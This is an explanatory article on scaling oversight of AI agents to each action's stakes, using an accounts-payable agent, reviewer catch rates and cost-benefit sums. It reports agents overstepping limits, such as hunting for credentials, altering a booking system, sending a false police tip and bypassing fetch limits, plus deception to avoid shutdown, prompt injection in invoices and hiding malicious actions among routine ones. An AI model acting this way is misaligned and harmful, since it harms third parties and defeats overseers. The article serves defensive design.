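# Matching the oversight of AI agents to the stakes of each action

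## What does it mean to match oversight to the stakes of an action?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking a series of actions through software tools. A chatbot produces text for a person to act on, whereas an agent can itself open files, query databases, send messages and move money. Researchers have not settled on one definition, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, which is close to common usage. An action, which engineers also call a tool call, is one operation that the agent asks a tool to carry out, such as reading a file or sending a payment.

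An action's stakes are the harm it could cause if it were wrong, unauthorised or malicious, and they vary widely. Matching oversight to stakes means deciding for each action how closely to watch it, how much of it to record and whether it needs someone's permission first. Offices have long done this with people, for example by letting a clerk approve the purchase of stationery but not of a building.

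An agent that handles accounts payable, the bills a company owes to its suppliers, might read an invoice, draft an email querying a line on it, change a supplier's bank details, pay a $40 bill and pay a $400,000 bill. Reading the invoice changes nothing, and the draft has no effect until someone sends it. A small firm would find losing $40 a nuisance, but losing $400,000 could leave it unable to pay its staff.

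Changing the supplier's bank details moves no money itself, but it sends every later payment to the new account, so its stakes are easy to underrate. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* describes a common scam in which a fake supplier writes to announce new payment details. *Business Email Compromise (BEC)*, an advice page from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), recommends confirming any such change through a second channel. IC3 puts 2025 losses from business email compromise, the broader category that includes this scam, at $3 billion. The stakes of an action therefore depend on more than the amount of money it moves, and a later section sets out criteria for judging them.

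Similar software is already in use. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent reads invoices from a mailbox, matches them to suppliers and drafts the accounting entries without human approval. A person must approve before it creates a new supplier or turns a draft into a purchase invoice.

### What an overseer can vary

The bluntest measure is to forbid an action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, recommends lists of denied actions and constraints that an agent cannot override. One of its prohibitions is that agents should not change their own privileges. An accounts agent has no legitimate reason to raise its own payment limit, so nobody needs to review requests to do so.

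A company can also confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits how many systems, records or people its actions can affect. Sandboxes work well for trying out code, but they help much less with payments, which have to leave the sandbox to reach the recipient. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, makes the general point that a sandbox may stop a command that wipes a disk but cannot determine whether the user authorised a particular email or file transfer.

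Approval beforehand means that the action waits until a person or a program allows it. The program may be a fixed rule or a permission checker, which is a separate AI model that rules on the agent's proposals in place of a person. The system also needs a fallback for when no reviewer answers in time. In AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of the guidance that Amazon's cloud-computing business gives its customers, the usual fallback is to block the operation.

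Monitoring during execution lets the agent proceed while a person or program watches and can interrupt. People seem to move towards this as they get used to an agent. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

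Logging and later review happen after the action and do not delay the agent. They suit actions that someone can undo. A log supports an audit but cannot prevent an irreversible effect, as Surapani and colleagues note, so in the $400,000 example it would only record exactly when the money left.

In practice people combine these measures, and not always according to the stakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that they set constraints in advance, followed execution as it happened and checked results afterwards. The amount of oversight depended on risk and the importance of the task, but also on trust and time pressure. Time pressure doesn't reduce the harm from a wrong payment, so one reason to write a scheme down is to settle the level of scrutiny before people are in a hurry.

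### A three-tier scheme

A tier is a class of actions that share the same monitoring, logging and approval requirements. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* offers a simple published scheme with three. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead autonomously. Medium-risk actions go ahead too, but the operator learns of them. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit human approval. For the accounts agent, a company might fill it in like this:

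| Action | Tier | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Act freely | The tool runs and the log gains an entry |
| Draft an email | Act freely | The draft waits in a folder for a person to send |
| Pay $40 to a known supplier | Act and notify | The payment goes out and the finance team gets a notice |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Wait for approval | A person phones the supplier on a known number first |
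| Pay $400,000 | Wait for approval | A person checks the invoice, the order and the payee first |

The third row is debatable. The baseline in AWS's page on critical decisions is to let an agent read freely, send low-risk changes to one reviewer, and require stricter approval for deletions, messages to outsiders and all financial transactions. Under that baseline, the $40 payment would also wait for approval. Both positions are defensible, but a company that pays two thousand small bills a month would have to approve every one of them under AWS's baseline.

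How much the middle tier protects the user depends on what they can do in response to the notice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which describes nearly the same three tiers, adds a brief window, thirty seconds in its example, in which the user can cancel before the action becomes final. If nobody looks at the screen during that window, the action goes ahead just as it would if the agent were acting freely, although it is better logged.

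The two payments in the table probably run through the same tool, so a scheme that sorts tools by name cannot separate them. The rule has to look at the details of the call. AWS gives an example from public benefits: an agent may approve a routine renewal of food assistance by itself if the household's income has not changed and the model's confidence score is at least 92%, while any change of income sends the case to a caseworker. A prohibition in that rule language overrides every permission. The accounts version might let payments under $100 through, provided that nobody has altered the payee's bank details in the past month. (Without that proviso, a $40 payment to an account the agent changed a minute ago would pass as routine.)

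*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that can handle actions nobody thought to list. The program applies the prohibitions first and the automatic permissions second, then sends any action that neither set covers to a person. This delays some harmless actions, but an unnecessary delay usually does less harm than letting a harmful action through.

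### Rating the action and rating the system

Many risk schemes rate a whole system or deployment. *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, by kenhuangus, summarises the four scopes of AWS's scheme, which range from systems with no agency, which only read and follow fixed steps, to fully autonomous systems that start their own work. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, likewise assesses a proposed use of agents by factors such as what untrusted content the agent takes in, what it can do and how large the blast radius is.

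Such ratings help a company decide whether to deploy an agent at all and what access to give it, but they are a poor guide to how much oversight its next action needs. If the company rates the accounts agent by its most dangerous action, someone must sign off every invoice it opens, but if it rates the agent by its typical action, the $400,000 goes out without anyone checking it. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat each tool call as the thing to authorise. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, partly in response to what it reads, so whoever grants it broad access at the start does not know what sequence of calls they are permitting.

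The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the danger with an invented procurement agent. The company gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, modifies contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every call. A check on each payment would have given someone a chance to notice. (The agencies do not conclude that per-action checks make broad access safe. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out paying $400,000 bills altogether.)

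Speed is the other reason to rate actions. In Anthropic's data, the median Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. An accounts agent working at a similar pace could read the invoice, draft the query, change the bank details and request both payments within a minute, passing through all three tiers. Nobody can re-rate a deployment that fast, but a program can look up the tier of each call as the agent makes it.

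The strictest tier may also cover few actions. Across nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made those classifications, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where much of the work can be undone, so an agent that pays bills would have a higher share. Still, the figure suggests that most of what agents do could run with light oversight. That matters because people cannot review everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that human approval of each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of actions. Even where it is possible, reviewers become less attentive with repetition, a problem known as approval fatigue.

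### Where the harm comes from

An oversight scheme has to cover more than sabotage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the company's permission checker, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first is overeager behaviour, in which the agent pursues the user's request but goes further than the user would allow. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. A more everyday case reached the Australian press in August 2026. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes how an AI assistant for booking gym classes altered the booking system to reserve beyond the permitted period, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate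 (2026) responded by advising people to have a human review and approve what agents do. An overeager accounts agent might create a new supplier record because an invoice matched none of the existing ones.

Honest mistakes are different, because the agent has misjudged what its action will affect. Anthropic describes a case in which a user typed "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster. The accounts agent could make the same mistake with two suppliers whose names are nearly identical.

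An attacker can also plant instructions in a document or web page to redirect the agent that reads it from the user's task to the attacker's. Security specialists call this prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices with invisible text aimed at agents that process email. These attacks complicate the top row of the table, because reading an invoice changes no record but can change what the agent does next. That is a good reason to check the later actions even when the earlier ones looked harmless.

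The fourth source is a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic wrote around the time of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not see this in practice, but it has released several models since. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, and they warn of agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down.

Any of the four causes could lead the accounts agent to change a supplier's bank details, and a gate on that action works without anyone diagnosing which one it was. But the cause affects how far a reviewer should trust the agent's explanation. AWS wants each request to a human reviewer to include the agent's reasoning, which is sensible if the likely problem is a mix-up between suppliers. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before its permission checker reviews the case, so that the agent cannot talk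 the checker into a bad decision.

### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

Whoever or whatever sits at the gate will make errors of two kinds. The miss rate is the share of dangerous or unauthorised actions that a reviewer lets through. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that a reviewer stops. (Anthropic calls them the false-negative and false-positive rates.)

Suppose the accounts agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and 990 are fine. A reviewer stops 8 of the dangerous ones and lets 2 through, a miss rate of 20%. The same reviewer stops 99 of the fine ones, a false-block rate of 10%. Only 8 of the 107 stopped actions were dangerous. The two rates have different denominators, and it is a mistake to merge them into one accuracy score, because a reviewer who approved everything would be right 990 times out of 1,000 and still miss every dangerous action.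 In practice, Anthropic's checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 overeager ones.

Neither rate measures how much money a miss loses. Suppose a check costs $10 of someone's time and always catches a bad payment, and the company never recovers a bad payment once it has gone out. The check is worth making when the probability that the payment is bad, multiplied by the amount, exceeds $10. That means a probability above 1 in 4 for the $40 bill and above 1 in 40,000 for the $400,000 bill. The company can therefore tolerate a fairly high miss rate on small bills but needs a very low one on large bills. It can accept many more false blocks on the large bills to achieve this, because delaying a legitimate payment for an hour usually costs far less than losing $400,000.

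## Why not review every action equally closely?

The $10 check on a payment looked like a good bargain partly because it never missed a problem. Real reviewers miss many, and they seem to miss more as requests pile up. If reviewers had unlimited attention that never flagged, a company could have a person review every read, edit and payment and lose only speed.

### What 1,053 testers let through

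The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which explains why the company's coding agent would stop asking most users for permission by default. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

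The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's permission checker stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of those that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate did not change with session length.

The checker stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped 6 that the checker allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and that 110 got past both. Adding a tester behind the checker would therefore have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. Testers stopped 13.6% of all the commands, but they caught only 6 of the 116 that the checker let through, or about 5%, which is a rough figure because there were so few cases. A company that adds a person as a second line of defence shouldn't assume that the person will catch as large a share of what the checker lets through as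 of commands overall.

The 13.6% may understate how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had nothing of their own at risk. Someone who approves a deletion in a throwaway environment may have noticed the danger and not cared. The figure may also overstate people's care, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command at work can look ordinary. The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, since each tester met only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Still, the fall fits the approval fatigue that Anthropic had described in May.

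Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result to justify a change it was making. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, list the usual blind spots of such first-party evidence: independent replication, complete denominators, fair comparison and durability. The denominator missing here is the harmless prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers or the checker blocked acceptable commands in this experiment, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. (The 0.4% false-block rate that the company measured earlier on ordinary actions makes that explanation unlikely.)

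Other studies put people's catch rate much higher. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or deny all 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants blocked 59.6% of those, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game about supervising a coding agent and found that the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats.

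Neither of these studies put anything real at risk, so the lack of consequences can't by itself explain Anthropic's low figure. A more likely reason is that dangerous actions were rarer in Anthropic's test. About 39% of Yan's actions and 34% of Wauters's commands were ones to stop, and Wauters's players knew to expect them, whereas Anthropic's testers met a single planted command in a whole session. Real work is much closer to Anthropic's test. But the studies also differ in their participants, wording and kinds of action, so the comparison can't show that this is the cause.

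The catch rate also varies a lot within each study. Yan's participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but approved a public post announcing the user's travel only 21% of the time. Wauters's players missed 12% of blatantly destructive commands and 35% of commands that went outside the task's scope, for example by reading stored credentials.

### Habits that switch the prompts off

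In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic takes this as a sign of reflexive clicking, but the approval rate alone can't establish that, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, yet stopped 90% of overeager actions in tests.

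Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of its requests for a single permission. Part of the gap is surely due to preference, since a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different approach. Still, the gap shows that people are willing to say no when they have an opinion about the question.

Many users go further and stop the prompts from appearing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules allow, for example, any command that starts with "python". The two are nearly equivalent in practice, because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. About 62% had used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for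 shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff had allowed every "python" command.

The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* largely cited tiredness and hurry to explain how closely they read permission requests. One who read every request called it exhausting. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool. A third interviewee, with three hours to deliver, read nothing and just tested the result. In the survey that followed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. All of this is self-reported, so it probably overstates how careful people are.

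Many respondents already adjust their attention to the stakes informally, with 76.6% saying they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The study also warns against software that learns from past approvals, because a long run of clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants.

Some of these habits lead to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear (some reports fall under both). Because the reports cover only accidents, they don't show how often sessions without permission prompts go well.

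Anthropic compared sessions from both modes that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those where the checker decided. Users choose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they do in each. The comparison also relies on a model's grading.

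### When a review pays for itself

The break-even sum for the $10 check needs one more term, for the chance that the check works. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that a review catches it, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the company pays c and still bears p × L × (1 − d), the harm that slips past the reviewer. The review is the cheaper option when

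c + p × L × (1 − d) < p × L, which simplifies to p × L × d > c.

Most of this reasoning is old. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out the standard cost-loss model, citing sources going back to 1977. That model matches the earlier calculation for a check that never misses an error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that survive review and reaches an equivalent condition, so no single confidence threshold suits document fields whose errors have different consequences. The cost c should cover more than reading time, because reviewers also stop harmless work. Wauters's players blocked a routine command for deleting old build files 45% of the time.

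Suppose the accounts agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each review costs $1. The figures below are invented, but the stakes still vary widely from one action to the next.

| Action | Number a day | Chance of harm (p) | Loss (L) | Expected loss per action | A $1 review pays if it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 900 | 0.1% | $20 | $0.02 | Never pays |
| Edit | 90 | 0.5% | $500 | $2.50 | More than 40% |
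| Payment | 10 | 1% | $50,000 | $500 | More than 0.2% |

With no review at all, the expected loss is $18 a day from reads, $225 from edits and $5,000 from payments, or $5,243 in total. Now let the company review everything, and let the catch rate sink to 5%, the figure for Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts. The reviews prevent about $262 of loss and cost $1,000, which leaves the company about $738 a day worse off than if it had reviewed nothing. If it reviews only the ten payments, at the 17% that testers managed early in a session, it prevents $850 of loss for $10 and gains $840. (Both catch rates come from coding commands, so for payments they are only stand-ins.)

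Fatigue explains much but not all of that difference. If the reviewer maintained 17% across all 1,000 actions, reviewing everything would still lose about $109 a day. Even a perfect review of a read action saves only two cents on average.

The payments-only scheme still leaves an expected loss of about $4,393 a day, because a reviewer who catches 17% of bad payments misses the other 83%. The rule justifies a much more expensive check on each payment. If phoning the supplier costs $20 and catches 90% of bad payments, the company gains $4,300 a day, about five times what it gains from the quick look.

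### Reviews compete for the same attention

A review that is worth making on its own can still do harm if it makes the reviewer worse at more valuable ones. The sum so far leaves this out because it treats d as a fixed property of each action, when one tired person may be doing all the reviews. In the example, each percentage point of catch rate on payments is worth $50 a day. Suppose the reviewer could catch half of the harmful edits. Reviewing all 90 edits would then pass the test and gain $22.50 a day, but if the extra reading lowered the catch rate on payments by half a percentage point, the company would lose $25 a day there.

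Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this effect with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the system sends every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42% when it sends only the 64% that look riskiest. Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so the simulation shows how extra review could reduce safety, but not that it does so with real people. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect also looks optimistic compared with Anthropic's 17%.

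An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation, when the system refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, this attack succeeds 40% of the time with 50 filler actions. When the system refers 26%, the attack fails every time until the attacker uses about 100 filler actions.

In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), a reviewer's time becomes more valuable as the volume of actions to review grows, so an action must be riskier to be worth checking.

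Yan's experiment gives a reason to doubt that people review more carefully when they see fewer prompts. Another group of participants wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence before the simulated day began, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. These participants approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40.3% among the people who judged every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. The groups didn't see the same mix of actions, and 18 prompts may be too few for much fatigue to build up, so the result doesn't rule out that fewer prompts improve attention. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which models fatigue over a session, concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter, which is consistent with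 Yan's result.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, would put the effort into the reviewer instead. They argue that long use of automation wears down the skills that oversight needs. They want developers to build in deliberate friction at important points, and employers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. In the rule's terms, they would raise d rather than choose where to apply it. The two approaches support each other, since a company can slow reviewers down and rotate them for ten payments a day but not for a thousand actions. But their argument also raises a problem for tiering, because a reviewer who sees only exceptional cases may lose the feel for what a normal one looks like.

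### What an unreviewed tier can hide

People who use the rule must estimate p, L and d, and they usually know none of them well. This uncertainty matters less for payments and reads, which are at the extremes, than for edits. Even if bad payments are ten times rarer than assumed and review catches only 17% of them, reviewing a payment still prevents an average of $8.50 in losses for $1. Reads would have to be about 300 times more harmful than assumed to be worth reviewing. For edits, a tenfold increase in the chance of harm would be enough to make review worthwhile.

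Nor is d a minor detail. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests when business agents are reliable enough to deploy, finds that the assumed success rate of human review, rather than the agents' own ability, governs how much of the reliability range is within reach. People may not even agree on which actions count as risky. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different temperaments, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe where the cautious one labelled 45. (Real reviewers might agree more, or less.)

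A harder objection is that an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose one read in 100,000 exposes a customer database, at a cost of $1 million. The agent would do this about three times a year, and the risk would add $10 to the expected loss from each read, enough to make reviewing every read look worthwhile. Harm can also build up in actions that nobody reviews. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox without review, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could act there without the reviewer seeing it.

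Errors can also spread from one tier to another. An unreviewed edit to a supplier's record may send a later payment to the wrong account, in which case $500 was the wrong figure for that edit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the expected harm per action rise with the share of actions left unreviewed. For an agent whose harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy is then to review about a fifth of its actions. If errors didn't spread, the cheapest policy would be to review none. The model assumes that reviews catch everything and that all actions are alike, so a fifth isn't a target to copy. But the result does show that leaving a whole tier unreviewed can be a mistake even when no single action in it, considered separately, justifies the cost of a review.

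The best reply to these objections is to review a random sample of actions from the low tiers. The company might pick 2% of the reads, 18 a day, and have someone examine them afterwards, with enough time to trace what each one led to. By the allocation rule these reviews lose money, because they will catch almost nothing. But the company can use them to estimate p and L and so check whether it put the tier in the right place. Because the sample is random, the results apply to the whole tier, and neither an agent nor an attacker can predict which actions someone will examine. Sampling also keeps reviewers familiar with ordinary cases, which partly answers the objection from Mitchell and colleagues.

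After 30 days the company has examined 540 reads. If none was harmful and the examiner missed nothing, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.56% of reads are harmful. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the sample size.) At $20 per harmful read, the average loss is at most 11 cents a read, well below the $1 a review costs. If the examiner catches only 17% of harmful reads, that limit on the harmful share rises to about 3.3%. The sample would also miss any given one of those million-dollar reads 49 times in 50. For rare and very large losses, it makes more sense to forbid access to the database or to put such reads in a higher tier.

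A company can test its reviewers to learn how much they miss. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors in the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers catch, which is roughly what Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. It also recommends setting a maximum review load per person for each risk tier, and reserving some decisions for people to make themselves so that they stay in practice. Reviewers who know about the planted errors may be more alert than usual, so the measured catch rate is likely to be higher than the normal rate.

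Teams can also track outcomes to check whether a light tier of review is too light. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, describes a classifier that decides whether zero, one or two people must approve each change to the product's code. Some parts of the code always require a person. The team tracks reversals and incidents, and treats a rise in either as a sign that it has cut review too far. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team reversed fell by over 40%. Automated tests and AI reviewers also examine each change, so that fall can't be credited to lighter human review. A reversal also depends on someone noticing the fault, so a read that exposed customer data might never show up in the reversal rate.

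## How can the stakes of an action be judged?

The rule for when a review is worthwhile needs a figure for the loss an action could cause, and for most actions nobody has one. But people can usually tell whether an action has features that make a large loss possible. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond when a situation becomes riskier, varies six such features, including how many people an action affects and whether anyone can intercept it. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the actions of hijacked agents on three features. If money is added, the two lists cover most of what an accounts department would want to ask about an action.

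### Six criteria

Reversibility depends on where an action happens as well as what it does. Deleting a file is a nuisance if the drive keeps old versions, but may destroy the file for good if it keeps none. Owiredu-Ashley's test is whether the environment has an operation that restores the earlier state. Time matters too, since old versions that expire after 30 days can't be used to restore the file on day 31.

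An action's blast radius can be larger than the number of records it changes. Correcting a typo in a personal draft and correcting one in the company's invoice template each change one file, but a mistake in the template will appear in every later invoice. Shang and colleagues therefore treat the number of people or things an action touches directly as one feature, and how much else depends on them as another.

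One criterion is the money at risk. The request often states an amount, but the total commitment can be larger. A one-off $500 purchase and a three-year contract at $500 a month can show the same number on the screen, even though the contract commits the company to $18,000.

The sensitivity of data matters even when an action changes nothing. Reading server logs and reading patients' health records both leave the files unchanged, but an agent that has read the health records could reveal private information in a later email or web request.

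Effects on outsiders should be a separate criterion because the company can't repair them by itself. Owiredu-Ashley contrasts an agent that saves a note to a file only it can read with one that shares a sensitive document with an external party. The company can delete the note. It can withdraw access to the document, but it can't make the recipient forget the contents or return a copy.

The last criterion covers changes to permissions or to monitoring itself. Looking up the accounts agent's payment limit is harmless. Raising the limit, or switching off the payment log, does no damage at that moment either, but it makes later actions more dangerous or harder to catch. It may also change how the agent behaves. Among scenarios that agents had handled safely, Shang and colleagues found that removing the chance of review before the action made 45 of 86 unsafe, whereas increasing the number of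 people affected did so in 14 of 78. In one case, models that had held back customers' personal data sent it to an outsider once the user had authorised the sharing in advance and become unavailable. (Advance authorisation is a reason to go ahead, so carelessness may not explain all of the change.)

### By name, by arguments or by context

A coding agent may upload a project's files to a private online code repository many times a day as routine work. The same upload to a public repository may expose the company's source code, and any passwords left in it, to anyone who looks. Both uploads use the same tool, usually with the command "git push".

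The simplest way to classify actions is a table that gives each tool a fixed tier. It is fast, anyone can audit it, and an agent can't argue for a different tier. But it has to put a routine upload and one that leaks data in the same tier, so either every routine upload waits for approval or the leak goes out without it.

Fixed labels also miss tools that seem safe but can do the same harm as those labelled dangerous. Owiredu-Ashley tested a defence that removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email, from an agent in a simulated office. The attack success rate measured by the benchmark fell from 40% to zero. In one run, however, the agent invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and included the information in the invitation, which the benchmark missed because it checked only for an email.

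A classifier can also read the arguments, the details that an agent passes to the tool, such as a recipient or an amount. This works well for email, where an address outside the company's domain is easy to spot. It works less well for the code upload, because the command may refer to the destination only by a nickname such as "origin", which stays the same even if somebody makes the repository public.

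To tell the two uploads apart reliably, the program has to look up facts that aren't in the call: whether the repository is public now, what the files contain and what the user asked for. Similarly, some calls identify a calendar event only by a number, so Owiredu-Ashley's program checks the event itself to see whom the change would reach. Shang and colleagues give an even clearer example of why context matters, in which a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in one version and an intensive-care monitor in the other, but the tool and its arguments are identical in both.

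Context takes more work to check, and the lookup can fail or return stale information. An attacker may also have written some of the context, so the hosting service's visibility setting is much better evidence that a repository is private than a text file in the repository that says so. A company can sensibly let the tool's name set a minimum tier and use arguments and trusted context to raise the tier. Where a tool has both routine and dangerous uses, the company can let verified context lower the tier for the routine ones, such as uploads to a repository that the hosting service confirms is private.

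### "Retrieval" can include writing

A web tool described by words such as "search", "fetch" or "retrieve" can do more than take information in. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes all three in a list of safe keywords for classifying tool calls, although a dangerous keyword or signs of personal data can override them. Treating these words as safe is reasonable for a tool that can only query an internal database, but a browser that can load a page can often submit a form on it. Even loading a page can send information out, since an agent can put a customer's account number in the web address it requests.

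A browsing task that seems harmless can still reach outsiders, as when an AI model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, 2026, the model reached a police site about unsolved murders and filled in its tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which began "I may have information regarding this case". The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page did not describe a perpetrator.

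The site marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later, and called the delay unacceptable.

Bot Mutiny lists Anthropic's instructions to the model: never log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. These did not rule out submitting forms. Classifying the action by its effects would have shown that it sent a statement to an outside organisation, which might have spent detectives' time on it. Criteria based on the money at risk or the length of the form would not have flagged it, because no money was at risk and the form was only one page.

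Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude used web access for more than retrieval. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. A shortened link also defeats a simple check of a tool call's arguments, because the address in the call doesn't show where the request will end up. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Still, a tool can safely be labeled "retrieval" only if it can't submit, upload or run anything and can reach only approved destinations.

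### Two severity scales

Once a company has its criteria, it needs to turn them into levels. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels in a system that decides which tools to offer an agent for a given task.

| Level | What the tool can do |
|---|---|
| L1, safe | Read without side effects or access to sensitive data |
| L2, low | Take minor reversible actions, or read personal data that isn't sensitive |
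| L3, medium | Read sensitive data, or make changes that persist |
| L4, high | Take irreversible actions, or change security controls or system-level permissions |
| L5, critical | Cause large-scale harm, break into systems or severely compromise privacy |

Three AI systems (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen) labelled 6,108 tools from their names and descriptions. The researchers kept the label when all three systems agreed, took the middle vote when they differed by one level, and reviewed wider disagreements themselves. The labels describe what a tool could do in general, so they don't reflect the arguments or context of any particular call.

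Agreement depended heavily on how well the descriptions were written. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.856 for a collection with standardised descriptions and 0.523 for one with vaguer descriptions. In the vaguer collection, all three systems gave the same level to 45.7% of tools. Shang and colleagues cite Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

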